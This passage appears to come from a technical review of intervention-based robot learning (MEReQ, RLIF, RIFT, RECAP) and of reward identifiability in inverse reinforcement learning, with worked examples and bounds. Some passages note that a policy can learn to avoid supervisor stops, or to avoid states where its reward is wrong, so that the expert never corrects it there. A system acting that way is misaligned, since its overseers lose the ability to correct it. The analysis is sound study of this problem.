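MEReQ, Chen and colleagues' bottle-pushing algorithm, takes the first approach and runs all three steps of the cycle. It fits a residual reward to add to the unknown reward behind the robot's original policy.

The method assumes that the original policy π is a Boltzmann chooser for that unknown reward. Writing α for 1/β, so that a larger α means more random choices, this gives α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Now add a residual reward, and let Q_R be the resulting change in the action values. The new Boltzmann policy is

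$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_R(s,a)+\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

V(s) drops out because it is the same for every action. The computer can therefore find the new policy from the residual reward and the old policy, without the old reward. This technique is called *residual Q-learning*.

Suppose the robot arm makes a single choice between pushing the bottle high and pushing it low, with α = 1. The original policy pushes low 20% of the time, and the expert does so in 95% of takeovers. The residual reward for pushing low that raises 20% to 95% is ln(19 × 4), or about 4.3. MEReQ finds the residual reward gradually. It compares the features of the takeovers with those of the current policy in simulation, moves the reward weights in the direction of the difference, updates the policy and compares again. Once the difference is small, the robot goes back to work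 under supervision.

Takeovers are a biased sample of the expert's behaviour, since they start where the policy has already gone wrong. An expert who takes over because the arm is too high will spend the first few steps too high, which could make the preference for pushing low look weaker than it is. Takeovers also become scarce as the policy improves, so the estimate gets noisier. The algorithm partly makes up for this by counting the early part of each stretch without a takeover as expert behaviour, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge this is a heuristic.

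The MEReQ experiments ran each method with 8 random seeds and 10 rounds of data collection, and counted the expert steps needed to bring the takeover rate below 5%, 10% and 15%. To get below 5% on the bottle task, MEReQ needed about 2,340 expert steps, while ordinary maximum-entropy IRL starting from the same original policy needed about 2,980. On a highway driving task, the figures were about 2,250 and 4,330.

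The next table shows the total reward per run on the bottle task, for policies whose takeover rate had fallen to 10% or less.

| Method | What it does with the takeovers | Mean total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert | | −115.9 |
| MEReQ | Fits a residual reward, also using stretches without takeovers | −140.5 |
| HG-DAgger | Copies the expert's actions | −157.5 |
| MEReQ, takeovers only | Fits a residual reward | −184.7 |
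| Maximum-entropy IRL from the original policy | Fits a whole new reward | −214.1 |
| Weighted copying | Copies actions, with extra weight on takeovers | −228.1 |

Individual runs varied widely, but HG-DAgger, which learns no reward, did better than the version of MEReQ that used takeovers alone. The full version of MEReQ did better than HG-DAgger, and its lead seems to come from also using the stretches when the expert did not intervene. Starting ordinary IRL from the original policy brought little lasting benefit on this task. After one round, its takeover rate was as high as with a random start. GAIL-style training likewise loses the benefit of starting from a cloned policy when the reward starts out random.

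The tasks made reward recovery fairly easy. Chen and colleagues chose the features by hand, and in both tasks the expert's reward was the original reward plus one extra term, for keeping to the right-hand lane or for staying close to the table, so there was essentially one new weight to find. In the simulated bottle task, the expert took over by a fixed rule, mainly when the tip of the arm was more than 3 cm above the table for several steps, and this rule almost directly indicated the missing term.

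A smaller experiment used a human supervisor instead of the simulated one, with three trials per method and a 5% threshold. When a real robot arm pushed a bottle, MEReQ needed an average of 423 human steps, compared with 564 for IRL from the original policy and 879 for IRL from a random one. The difference was clearer on the highway task, where MEReQ needed 654 steps and IRL from the original policy needed 1,270. These results are encouraging, but they come from very few trials and measure effort saved, not the quality of the reward.

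MEReQ's reward would be hard to test by retraining, because it is incomplete. A residual reward for keeping the arm low does not reward getting the bottle to the goal. Training a new robot would also require the original policy, with α log π used in place of the unknown original reward. This substitution works in the environment where that policy was trained, because the V terms cancel along each trajectory. They may not cancel on a table with different friction, so the combined reward could transfer badly even if the residual reward were exactly right.

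### Making the takeover a penalty

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses no features. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each intervention and 0 to every other step, then runs ordinary RL. The expert only has to step in more often when the policy is doing badly, and the expert's actions during a takeover don't have to be good. This is a weaker requirement, since many people can recognise bad driving without being good drivers.

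The theory reflects this. Luo and colleagues model a supervisor who acts according to one policy but judges the robot by the value function of another, called the reference policy. The supervisor steps in when, by that value function, their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a margin δ. Under some assumptions about this supervisor, RLIF's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

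$$\min\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\ V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here V\* is the best possible value, and ε is the rate at which the learner departs from the two policies. DAgger's bound has V\* − V^exp in place of the minimum. If the best value is 100, the expert's own driving has a value of 20, and their judgement corresponds to a policy with a value of 90, then the first part of the bound is 80 for DAgger and 10 for RLIF.

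Simulated experiments show the same pattern. Luo and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with an expert that scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is a good reference expert. RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger reached 12. With a similarly weak expert in a pen-turning task, RLIF scored 64 and HG-DAgger scored 29. The learner can therefore become far better than the expert who corrects it. But much of the information came from the supervisor's value function, and results got worse when Luo and colleagues made that function less accurate. With randomly timed interventions, the walker scored 19, but a one-legged hopper still scored 75, so the timing can't explain all of the hopper's success.

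The method also worked with a human supervisor on a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, reaching a 100% success rate within six rounds, or about 20 minutes. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time.

### Many ways to avoid being stopped

RLIF is the method that never landed in Pronovost and colleagues' lunar lander experiment. They use a geometric analysis to explain how it can beat its expert in one setting and fail completely in another.

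In a simple version of the cup robot example, the robot waits, walks slowly or walks fast at each moment. Its occupancy consists of three shares, one for each action, that add up to one. The possible occupancies therefore form a triangle whose corners are "always wait", "always slow" and "always fast". In larger problems they form a many-sided solid called a polytope, but the reasoning is the same.

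The intervention rate is a weighted sum of the shares. If the supervisor stops the robot only for walking fast, the rate is lowest along the whole edge from "always wait" to "always slow", even though the robot delivers cups at the "always slow" end and stands still at the other. If the supervisor also intervenes when the robot waits, only the "always slow" corner has the lowest rate. In general, the policies with the lowest intervention rate make up a *face* of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or something much larger. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by how much the true reward varies across this face. If it varies by at most some small amount, any policy on the face is within that amount of the best one there.

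RLIF does not rank the policies on the face, so it tends towards the most random one. In the example, the robot would wait half the time and walk slowly the other half.

Their remedy, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), chooses the point on the face that is closest to the original policy. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big]$$

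where φ is the probability of an intervention, π₀ is the original policy, ω is a small number such as 0.001, and D_KL measures how far the new policy's choices are from the original's. The computer solves this by residual Q-learning, as in MEReQ, but with the penalty for interventions in place of a fitted reward.

Suppose the original policy waits 20% of the time, walks slowly 50% and walks fast 30%. RIFT nearly eliminates fast walking and keeps the other two in their original proportions, so the robot waits 29% of the time and walks slowly 71%. That is better than RLIF's even split. But if the original policy waits 60% of the time and walks slowly only 10%, the robot waits 86% of the time after RIFT, which is worse than RLIF's result. How well RIFT works depends on how much useful information about the task the original policy already contains.

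RIFT formally guarantees only that its policy never has a higher intervention rate than the original, and has a strictly lower one unless the original rate was already as low as possible. This holds because the objective penalizes a policy for differing from the original, so another policy can score better than the original only by having fewer interventions. The argument doesn't involve the true reward. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that if the face contains at least two occupancies, then whichever one a rule chooses, some reward makes another one better.

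In simulation, the lander succeeded 99% of the time with RIFT and 62% with RLIF when the supervisor stopped it immediately after an error. When the stop came 32 or more steps after the error, RIFT stayed at 99%, while RLIF fell to 1 or 2%. RIFT also reached 95% when the supervisor missed 99% of the errors. False alarms lowered RIFT's success rate more. Both methods succeeded about 60% of the time when a typical successful run had a 99% chance of an unjustified stop.

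Pronovost and colleagues also built a case where RIFT should fail. They trained an original policy on the intervention penalty alone, so it contained no other information about the task. This policy landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed it.

How the software recorded a stop also mattered. When Pronovost and colleagues marked each stop as the true end of an episode, with no penalty, the policy still learned to avoid stops because ending an episode cut off all future reward. Its success rate collapsed. A designer can therefore strongly reward a policy for avoiding the supervisor without explicitly specifying that reward.

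All the supervisors in these experiments were programs. Real people's delays and errors are probably less regular, and the tests with delays and noise only partly cover this difference. RIFT also doesn't recover a reward. It in effect optimises log π₀ plus a penalty for being stopped, and log π₀ depends on the environment in which the original policy learned.

### Reading a falling intervention rate

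A low intervention rate puts a limit on the value gap if the supervisor applies the same standard everywhere. Take a supervisor who steps in whenever the robot's action is worse than the best action by more than B points of future reward, as in most of Pronovost and colleagues' experiments. If this supervisor never has to step in, each step loses at most B, and the discounted total loss is at most

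$$B+\gamma B+\gamma^2 B+\dots=\frac{B}{1-\gamma}$$

The loss can still be large. In the lander experiments, the strictest supervisor had B = 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so a policy with no interventions could in principle be 100 points worse than the best one. For comparison, a successful landing is worth at least 200 points before discounting. A more tolerant supervisor, with B = 5, could miss a loss of 500 points.

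The rate also falls if the supervisor becomes more tolerant while the policy stays the same. Comparing rounds therefore requires a fixed standard, which is easy to maintain with a simulated expert but harder with a person who gets tired.

In the bottle experiment, every learner in the table above reached a takeover rate of 10% or less, but their average rewards were still about 25 to 112 points below the expert's. Part of the difference was in how smoothly the arm moved. The expert's reward included a penalty for abrupt movement, but the takeover rule considered only the height of the arm and the progress of the bottle, so a supervisor following it had no reason to step in over a jerky but otherwise successful push. Chen and colleagues compared the distribution of the arm's acceleration under each policy with the expert's, using a measure on which 0 means identical. MEReQ scored 0.46 and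 HG-DAgger 0.71.

A falling intervention rate is even weaker evidence about the reward. Once the expert stops intervening, the algorithm gets no new information about what the expert dislikes, and by then the policy may be avoiding the states where the reward is wrong. If the cup robot learns to go around the kitchen, the expert can't correct its behaviour near the stove, so a reward that is badly wrong there will stay wrong. The policy determines which mistakes the expert sees, and therefore also shapes the data from which the algorithm infers the reward.

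### RECAP: corrections with a reward from elsewhere

Large robot systems can use corrections without inferring the expert's reward. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own practice in a method called RECAP. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

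Physical Intelligence, the company behind the method, calls the corrections "coaching" and distinguishes them from practice, in which the robot has to learn from its own flawed attempts. Copying those attempts would teach it to repeat its mistakes, so it needs a way to tell better actions from worse ones.

The reward that does this comes from a person marking each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step subtracts one point, and a failed attempt gets a large extra penalty at the end. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the remaining total from the current camera images. Suppose it predicts 50 more steps to success, then 30 steps later predicts 15 more. The robot is now expected to take 45 steps instead of 50, and this 5-step improvement is the *advantage* of the actions in between.

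RECAP marks actions with a high enough advantage as positive and the rest as negative, then trains the policy on all of them with the mark as an extra input. At deployment, RECAP sets this input to positive so that the policy produces the kind of action that went with good progress. RECAP always marks human corrections as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This is reasonable if the corrections are good, but RECAP has no way to detect a bad one.

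Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would be enough. An operator who takes over disrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies even with skilled operators, and takeovers are a poor way to teach subtle things such as overall speed. In their system, corrections mostly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it might not find by itself.

Their results by round fit this description, though they don't isolate the effect of corrections:

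- *Folding T-shirts and shorts.* The robots made 300 attempts per round with no corrections at all. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour had risen by about 50% after the second.
- *Assembling boxes.* Each round had 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections. The hourly output fell after the first round, then reached about twice its starting level after the second.
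- *Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up.* Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, brought the success rate to 97%.

So two of the three tasks improved without any fresh expert actions. For the boxes, Amin and colleagues don't report a run with the same number of attempts but no takeovers, which would have shown how much the corrections contributed. On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, training on both the robot's attempts and the corrections more than doubled hourly output and roughly halved failures.

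The rounds are also less cumulative than in MEReQ. Amin and colleagues keep all the data but restart both networks from the same pretrained versions each round, which they found helped to avoid drift. There is no inferred reward that could drift away from the expert's aims, so drift here means that the networks gradually get worse over repeated training.

The reward measures only success and speed, so the same formula works for coffee and for laundry. It covers new tasks because a person can judge the result of each one, and more rounds don't make it more general. The value function changes from round to round, but it predicts how well the robot will do, which depends on both the task and the policies that collected its data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, included an adapted RECAP among its comparison methods, with a separate value network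 for each task instead of a shared one.

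## Can the reward become more general if the environment never changes?

If the environment never changes, the reward can become more general only to a limited extent. More rounds give a more precise estimate of the parts of the reward that affect the expert's behaviour in that environment. But many rewards produce exactly the same behaviour there and can produce different behaviour once the environment changes. More data from the old environment can't show which of these rewards is correct.

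### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. (This assumes that the task never ends. If the robot could end a trip early, a bonus for every step would encourage it to dawdle.)

*Potential-based shaping* is a less obvious change that also leaves behaviour alone. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward R with

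$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. A designer might set Φ higher near the table, so that the robot earns a little for approaching it and pays this back for moving away. Over a whole trajectory, the extra terms add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The later potentials cancel in pairs, like the V terms in Xu and colleagues' argument. Only the starting state's potential remains, so every policy's value changes by the same amount.

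States that nobody reaches are another source of ambiguity. If the cellar is locked, no behaviour depends on the reward for being there. The problem is worse when the expert never makes mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the reward can then vary almost freely in any state the expert avoids, as long as going there doesn't become worthwhile. A Boltzmann expert tries every action occasionally, so with unlimited data the reward is completely undetermined only in unreachable states. Expert corrections also cover new states, but they don't remove the ambiguity from shaping, because shaping cancels out from any starting state, including one reached by mistake.

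Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ambiguity does no harm while the task stays the same, because the learner can copy the first demonstration.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot stands in a hallway with two doors. Door a leads to room X, where guests are waiting, and door b leads to room Y, which is empty. The true reward is 1 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y. The trip ends when the robot reaches either room, and there is no discounting.

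Now suppose reward recovery returns 0 for choosing door a, −1 for choosing door b, and 0 for either room. Under both rewards, door a is better by one point. A perfect expert would always choose a, and a Boltzmann expert with β = 1 would choose it 73% of the time, whichever reward was true.

Then a builder swaps the rooms, so a leads to Y and b leads to X. A robot trained on the learned reward still chooses a and brings its cups to an empty room. Even a thousand rounds in the old house would not have prevented this, because every demonstration and correction there was equally likely under both rewards.

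| Reward | Door a | Door b | Room X | Room Y | Best door before the swap | Best door after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a | b |
| Learned | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | a | a |
| Credit split equally | ¼ | −¼ | ¼ | −¼ | a | Tie |

The learned reward is a shaped version of the true one, with a potential of 1 for the hallway, 1 for X and 0 for Y. For example, choosing b in the hallway originally led to Y, so it earns the true reward of 0, plus 0 for Y, minus 1 for the hallway, which is −1. Shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal under any dynamics, provided the formula uses the state that actually comes next. But the learned reward depends only on the current state and action, so after the swap it still uses the potentials of the old destinations, and the shaping terms no longer cancel.

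Scoring the next state as well doesn't solve the problem, because the reward would then need an entry for going through door a and arriving in Y, which never happened in the old house. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value.

### What one environment can determine

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains with an *entropy-regularised* expert. Such an expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to Boltzmann choices. Suppose the learner knows the expert's policy π perfectly. For any function v that gives a number to each state, the reward

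$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

makes π the expert's best policy, and v is then the expert's value function. No other reward of this form, scoring states and actions, does so.

The learner therefore lacks one number per state. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 entries. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 free. Setting v to zero gives (1/β) log π(a|s), which with β = 1 is Xu and colleagues' starting reward. This reward describes which action the expert prefers in the old environment, but not why the expert prefers it.

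In the hallway example, the reward has four entries, and the expert's behaviour determines only one combination of them:

$$r(a) + r(X) - r(b) - r(Y) = 1$$

The *identifiable subspace* is what remains of the space of rewards after removing every direction in which the reward can change without affecting the expert's behaviour. Here it is a single line. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the best policy changes when the reward changes slightly in each direction. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate the parts of the reward that strongly affect the policy, but no number of demonstrations is enough for the parts that don't affect it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where behaviour under fixed dynamics determines the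 reward only up to shaping and changes in places the expert never goes.

More rounds do make the estimate of the identifiable part of the reward more accurate. If the learner estimates the one-point difference from how often the expert chooses each door, the standard error is about 0.23 after 100 trips and 0.023 after 10,000. Even 10,000 trips provide no information about the other three dimensions.

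### A second environment, or a less patient expert

Suppose the learner also watches the expert in the house with the swapped rooms. The expert now prefers b by one point, which gives a second equation:

$$r(a) + r(Y) - r(b) - r(X) = -1$$

Adding the two equations gives r(a) = r(b), and subtracting them gives r(X) − r(Y) = 1. So the doors themselves are worth the same, and X is worth one point more than Y. This is enough to determine the best door in any house where a trip consists of one door and one of these rooms, even if the doors lead to the rooms at random.

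The general argument works in the same way. Cao and colleagues write their formula for two experts who have the same reward but face different dynamics or use different discount factors. The two expressions must be equal, which gives one linear equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the two experts' value functions, which together contain 2|S| numbers for |S| states. If the equations leave only a constant undetermined, the learner knows the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive version of the condition. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same function, apart from trivial cases such as constants.

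Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. Write T_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, with a superscript for the environment. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

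The rank counts the independent equations, so a rank of 2|S| − 1 leaves only the constant undetermined. Many pairs of environments meet this condition. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions and found the required rank of 35 in all 100 trials. Two environments on a 100-square grid also met the condition when they differed only in how often the agent slipped to a neighbouring square.

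The environments can even be identical if the experts discount the future differently. In the hallway, the reward for a room comes one step after the choice of door. An expert with γ = 0.9 prefers a by 0.9 points and chooses it 71% of the time, while one with γ = 0.5 prefers it by 0.5 points and chooses it 62% of the time. If the reward were for the door itself, both would choose a 73% of the time. Comparing a patient expert with an impatient one therefore helps distinguish immediate rewards from later ones. The method requires both discount factors to be known and both experts to have the same reward, which would be hard to confirm for real people. Rolland and colleagues also suggest watching a single expert adapt as the environment changes, which seems more practical for a repeated cycle.

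Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be fully identified, however many experts there are, if the state includes a variable the robot can't influence. If the state includes the weather, for example, no expert's behaviour would reveal a bonus of five points for rain.

A policy can transfer to a new environment even when the full reward can't be identified. Rolland and colleagues show that observing experts in two environments gives enough information to train an optimal policy in a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward further. In their 400-state grid with random wind, the full reward couldn't be identified because the agent had no effect on the wind. Data from four experts under different wind patterns were still enough to train an optimal policy for any other pattern.

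### How different is different enough?

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. With a finite number of demonstrations, a pair of environments can pass the test and still be almost useless.

Suppose the second house is nearly the same as the first, except that each door leads to the wrong room 1% of the time. The expert now prefers a by 0.98 points instead of 1. Subtracting the equations gives 0.02 × (r(X) − r(Y)) = 0.02, so in principle the learner can still work out that X is worth one point more than Y. But this requires dividing by 0.02, which multiplies any error by 50. With 10,000 trips in each house, the standard error of the answer is about 1.6 points, so the learner can't be confident which room is better. If the second house swaps the rooms completely, the standard error is 0.016. Matching that accuracy with the nearly identical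 house would take 10,000 times as many trips.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a starker example. Actions have no effect on what happens next in the first environment and only a tiny effect in the second. The pair passes the rank test. Yet reversing the sign of the true reward, so that good states become bad, explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. A policy trained on the reversed reward does badly in a third environment, where actions matter.

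Their alternative to the rank test is an angle. The shaping changes that an environment can't detect form a subspace, and the subspaces of any two environments share the constants. The *second principal angle* measures how close they come to sharing another direction. It is zero when the rank test fails, and larger when the environments complement each other better. If the recovered reward makes both experts optimal to within ε̂, the loss of a policy trained on it in any new environment is at most

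$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where θ₂ is the angle, and η and σ depend on the problem. For small angles, halving the angle roughly quadruples the bound. The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting losses, because its constants can be enormous. With four actions and γ = 0.9, one factor alone is 4¹², or about 17 million.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the idea in a grid with two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, which increased the angle, and the recovered reward transferred better to two new grids. One had a south wind. The other had no wind, but each action did what another had done before, like the swapped doors.

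They also show that a reward learned in one environment can be good enough in very similar ones. The bound on the loss depends on the larger of two terms. One reflects errors in fitting the expert, which more rounds can reduce. The other grows with the difference between the environments, and more rounds don't affect it. For example, a reward learned on a dry floor may work on a slightly damp one, but more rounds on the dry floor won't make it work on ice.

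Villin and colleagues tested this directly by giving their learner one new expert demonstration in each round and measuring how well the recovered reward transferred. The environments were small and artificial, with 20 states and 5 actions. When the ten environments were equivalent, learning from one worked as well as rotating through all ten. As the environments became more diverse, learners restricted to one environment increasingly stalled.

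After 100 demonstrations from a uniformly diverse set, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.18 for IRL in a single environment and 0.03 for IRL that rotated through the set. Behavioural cloning in a single environment had a worst loss of 0.15, so copying the expert transferred slightly better than learning a reward. This experiment repeats reward recovery and policy improvement, but its fresh demonstrations aren't corrections of the learner's behaviour. It is still good evidence that new data about the expert isn't enough by itself. (How fast the loss falls also depends on which environments come next.)

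### Can assumptions replace the missing data?

One could reply that designers don't need to consider every possible reward. A sensible designer would rule out rewarding a robot for choosing a door, because that is an odd way to describe a delivery task. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that much of the earlier work relied on rules for preferring some rewards over others.

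One common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. In the hallway, this removes the entries for the doors and leaves r(X) − r(Y) = 1, so one house is enough to predict the right choice after the swap. Rolland and colleagues show that this restriction works under the same mathematical condition as watching two experts with different discount factors. The restriction therefore replaces a second expert if the true reward ignores actions.

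But suppose the expert doesn't care about the rooms and avoids b because the door is heavy. The expert would behave the same way in the old house, so the restricted learner would still infer that X is better. After the swap, it would send the robot through the heavy door for no reason.

The learner can sometimes tell from the data that a restriction is wrong. If a third door also led to X and the expert used it less than door a, no reward based only on the rooms could explain the difference. Cao and colleagues give the general test, a set of equations that usually has no solution unless the true reward is independent of actions. With only two doors, the equations always have a solution, so the learner cannot detect a wrong restriction this way.

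Even a correct restriction may not fully determine the reward. Every trip in the example goes from the hallway to a room, so raising the reward for the hallway and lowering it equally for both rooms doesn't change which room is better. Cao and colleagues show that, with deterministic dynamics, the learner can identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. X and Y are linked, but the hallway isn't linked to either. The difference between the hallway's reward and the rooms' rewards would matter if the robot could choose to stay in the hallway.

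Limiting the reward to a few known features can help even more. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, in which the firm can't influence shocks to its own productivity. Without restrictions on the reward, the rank was 552, below the 799 required to identify it. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, two experts were enough to identify it exactly. This assumption was correct because they had built the model with a reward of that form.

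Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the time-varying reward that explains the expert's policy with the fewest features, without choosing those features in advance. They recovered a reward in an open 5 × 5 grid, then trained policies on it in a grid with barriers and in one with sticky squares. They scored each policy by the log-likelihood it gave to the behaviour of an expert with the true reward, where values closer to zero are better. In the sticky grid, a policy trained on the true reward scored −1.22 and one trained on their recovered reward scored −1.24. Reusing the old policy scored −1.30, and maximum-entropy IRL scored −1.33. These results are encouraging, but the true reward used only two features, so the preference for few features suited the problem, and the method was given the expert's exact policy.

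With limited data, a preference for simplicity can also lead to a reward that is too simple. In another experiment, Shehab and colleagues looked for the reward that changed the fewest times during a 50-step task. The true reward changed five times. The method found about one change with 200,000 demonstrations and needed 8 million to find all five reliably. In a repeated cycle, the recovered reward would therefore seem to become richer over the rounds, but only because sampling error was shrinking.

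A restriction hides the ambiguity when its only justification is that it produces a single answer. One common restriction is to choose the reward with the smallest weights. In the hallway, this rule produces the last row of the table, which splits the credit equally between the doors and the rooms. After the swap, the two doors tie. The tie comes entirely from the rule, since nothing the expert did suggests it.

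A practical check is to find several rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well, train a policy on each, and compare the policies in the new environment. If the policies clearly disagree, the designer needs either evidence for the restriction or a demonstration from the new environment. Agreement is reassuring only if the rewards are varied enough. For example, policies trained only on rewards for rooms would agree on door b, even if the expert actually cared about the heavy door.

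## How quickly does the reward generalise when each round brings a new task?

The recovered reward can generalise quite quickly when each round brings a new task, but the speed depends mainly on who chooses the tasks. A learner that picks its own tasks can recover the whole reward from a few perfect demonstrations. If someone else picks them, the learner still makes only a limited number of serious mistakes, however many tasks it faces, but its reward can stay wrong in ways those tasks never exposed.

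### Surprising the human

Amin and colleagues split the reward into θ, which belongs to the human and stays the same in every task, and R, which belongs to the task and which the learner knows. In their example, R rewards a self-driving car for parallel parking, while θ covers general principles of good driving, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. For the cup robot, R might give a point for reaching today's table, and θ would cover spills and the cat.

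In each round, the robot receives a new task, including its dynamics, and proposes a policy that is optimal for R plus its current guess of θ. The person checks how far this policy's value falls below that of their own. If the shortfall is at most ε, nothing happens. Otherwise the round counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy. Values are averages per step, and each state's reward in θ lies between −1 and 1, so ε = 0.1 is a fairly demanding standard.

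This problem contains all three steps of the cycle, with exact planning in place of RL. The results are purely mathematical and cover both how many mistakes the policy makes and how close the guessed reward is to θ.

### When the learner chooses the tasks

If tasks of every kind are possible, two state rewards produce the same behaviour in all of them only when they differ by a constant. Amin and colleagues remove the constant by setting one reference state's reward to zero. They then build an environment where, from every other state, the robot can either stay there forever or move permanently to the reference state. The person will stay in state s if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leave if it is negative. The learner sets R(s), so each demonstration shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s).

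Suppose standing next to the cat has a true reward of −0.3. The robot initially knows only that the reward is between −1 and 1.

- With no bonus, the person leaves, so the reward is below 0.
- With a bonus of 0.5, the person stays, so it is above −0.5.
- With a bonus of 0.25, the person leaves, so it is between −0.5 and −0.25.

This is binary search. Each demonstration halves the range, so after seven the midpoint is within 0.01 of the true value. The number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to log(1/ε). It doesn't depend on the number of states, because the person demonstrates what to do from every state at once and each state can have its own bonus.

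The environment never changes in this construction. The learner avoids the ambiguity of a single environment by varying the known bonus. Amin and colleagues add that a slightly more complex proof works when the bonus is always zero and only the environment changes.

Binary search is difficult in practice because it moves towards the bonus at which staying and leaving are almost equally good, where a real person's choices are least reliable. If staying is better by 0.05 points, a Boltzmann expert with β = 1 stays only 51% of the time.

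### When someone else chooses the tasks

A learner usually cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks each task after seeing everything the learner has done.

Let x be the vector of a policy's occupancies or feature totals, scaled so that the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1. The policy's value is then (θ + R) · x, and θ contains d unknown weights. The algorithm works as follows:

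1. Keep an ellipsoid (a stretched ball in d dimensions) that contains the true weights, and use its centre c as the current guess.
2. In each task, propose the policy that is best for c + R.
3. After a mistake, compare the person's totals x\* with the robot's totals x, and discard the half of the ellipsoid that conflicts with the demonstration.
4. Fit the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining half.

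Suppose the robot believes that time near the cat and time on wet floor are equally bad, at −0.5 each. On one task, it can spend 40% of its trip near the cat or 50% on wet floor. It chooses the route near the cat, which scores −0.2 rather than −0.25, but the person objects and demonstrates the wet route. The cat must therefore matter more, relative to wet floors, than the robot thought, so the algorithm discards the half of the candidate reward functions in which it matters less.

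The discarded half never contains the truth. The person objected, so their policy is better by more than ε under the true reward. The robot chose its own policy, so that policy is at least as good under the robot's guess:

$$(\theta+R)\cdot(x^*-x)>\epsilon, \qquad (c+R)\cdot(x^*-x)\le 0$$

Subtracting the two removes the task reward:

$$(\theta-c)\cdot(x^*-x)>\epsilon$$

So θ lies on a known side of a plane through the centre c.

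By a standard result, cutting an ellipsoid through its centre and fitting a new one around the remaining half leaves at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) of the volume. With d = 10 this is e^(−1/22), or about 95.6%, so sixteen mistakes at least halve the volume.

The volume can't keep shrinking. Any discarded candidate θ′ satisfies (θ′ − c) · (x\* − x) < 0, and therefore (θ − θ′) · (x\* − x) > ε. The entries of x\* − x have absolute values that sum to at most 2, so at least one weight in θ′ must be wrong by more than ε/2. Candidates closer to the truth than that always survive. Even if θ sits in a corner of the allowed range, they fill a ball of radius ε/4. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, and comparing the two volumes limits the number of mistakes M:

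$$M\ \le\ 2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}\ =\ O\!\left(d^2\log\frac{d}{\epsilon}\right)$$

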